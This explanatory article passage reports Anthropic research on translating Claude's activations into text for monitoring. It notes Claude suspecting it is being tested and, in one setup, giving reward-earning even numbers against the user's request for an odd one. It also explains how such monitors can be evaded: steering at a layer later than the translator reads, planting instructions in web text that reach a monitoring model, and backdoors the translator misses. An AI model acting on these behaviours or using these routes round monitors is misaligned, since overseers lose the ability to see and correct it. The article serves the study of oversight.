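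The explanations contain many false statements, and further training didn't make them noticeably rarer. For example, the verbaliser's explanation for a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check the explanations' claims about the input text. Claims were more often right when they concerned the general theme rather than specific details, and when they recurred across several tokens rather than appearing once.

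The reconstructor provides a weaker check. Deleting a true claim usually worsens the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to show whether an individual claim is true.

All of these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can verify by reading it. The claims that matter most to a monitor are about what the model believes or intends. There is no record of those to check against, so the researchers could only test them indirectly. For example, when they rewrote evaluations to look more like real use, signs that Claude suspected a test became rarer or stayed the same.

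Activation oracles have similar problems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%. They found the oracles' false answers harder to recognise than the verbaliser's, because an oracle can generate a plausible story based on the question.

### Turning edited text back into activations

The reconstructor already turns text into activations, so it can also turn an edited explanation into a steering vector. Suppose z is the original explanation and z′ the edited one. The difference between their reconstructions gives a direction, which the researchers add to the model's activations at strength α:

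Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ / ‖Δ‖

Subtracting the two reconstructions cancels errors that they share.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, and the explanation indicated that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" and related words in the explanation to fit "mouse", then steered the model with the difference between the two versions. Claude then usually ended with "mouse" or "house", but the method succeeded only about half the time and some of the verses were odd. Replacing the activations with the edited version had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

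In a second test, a user asked for an odd number while the system prompt indicated that even numbers earned a reward, and Claude usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the explanation to say that even numbers earned a penalty. Steering with this edit produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it probably changed how Claude represented the reward and not just which words it favoured. But the setup was fragile, and the original behaviour didn't appear through Anthropic's public service.

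Editing the text therefore restores some control over the model to someone who can already add vectors to its activations, but not to a customer who sees only the translation. The reconstructor would save an attacker with that access effort, since he could describe the change he wants in a sentence instead of collecting pairs of texts or searching a list of features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have published trained translators for several open models, which users can already steer in other ways.

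### Attacks on the reader

An attacker can still mislead the person reading a translation when the translation is separate from the model's own reasoning. The translators in this study read one layer at a time. Information in a language model flows from earlier layers to later ones, so a vector added after the layer being read can't affect the activations the translator reads until it has changed the text the model writes. An attacker who knew which layer the translator reads could steer at a later one. Reading several layers would help, but it would take more compute.

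The explanations sometimes quote the input word for word, so an instruction hidden in a web page could reach another AI model that reads the explanations on behalf of a human. Nobody seems to have tested this. Keeping the explanations away from the original model wouldn't prevent it, because the instruction would still reach the model that monitors them.

A translator might also miss a backdoor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to put a backdoor's trigger into words even when other methods can detect it. A translator might also miss a backdoor like ThoughtSteer's, because each of its vectors looked correct in isolation and the verbaliser reads one vector at a time. Neither translation study tested a model that reasons in vectors.

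The compute required limits how much of a model's activity anyone can translate. Each explanation takes about 500 tokens, so translating every token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce about 5 million tokens of text. The researchers consider it impractical to translate transcripts much longer than that. Monitors therefore have to translate a sample of tokens, and they may miss important ones. On one evaluation, translations of 50 tokens from each response showed fewer signs that Claude suspected a test than Claude's own writing did.

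Anthropic has nevertheless used the explanations when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before deployment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat them as a source of hypotheses to confirm by other methods, and plan to use them in future audits to look for suspicions of being tested that a model does not write down. Lindsey says it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly, because models may do more of their thinking outside the written text.
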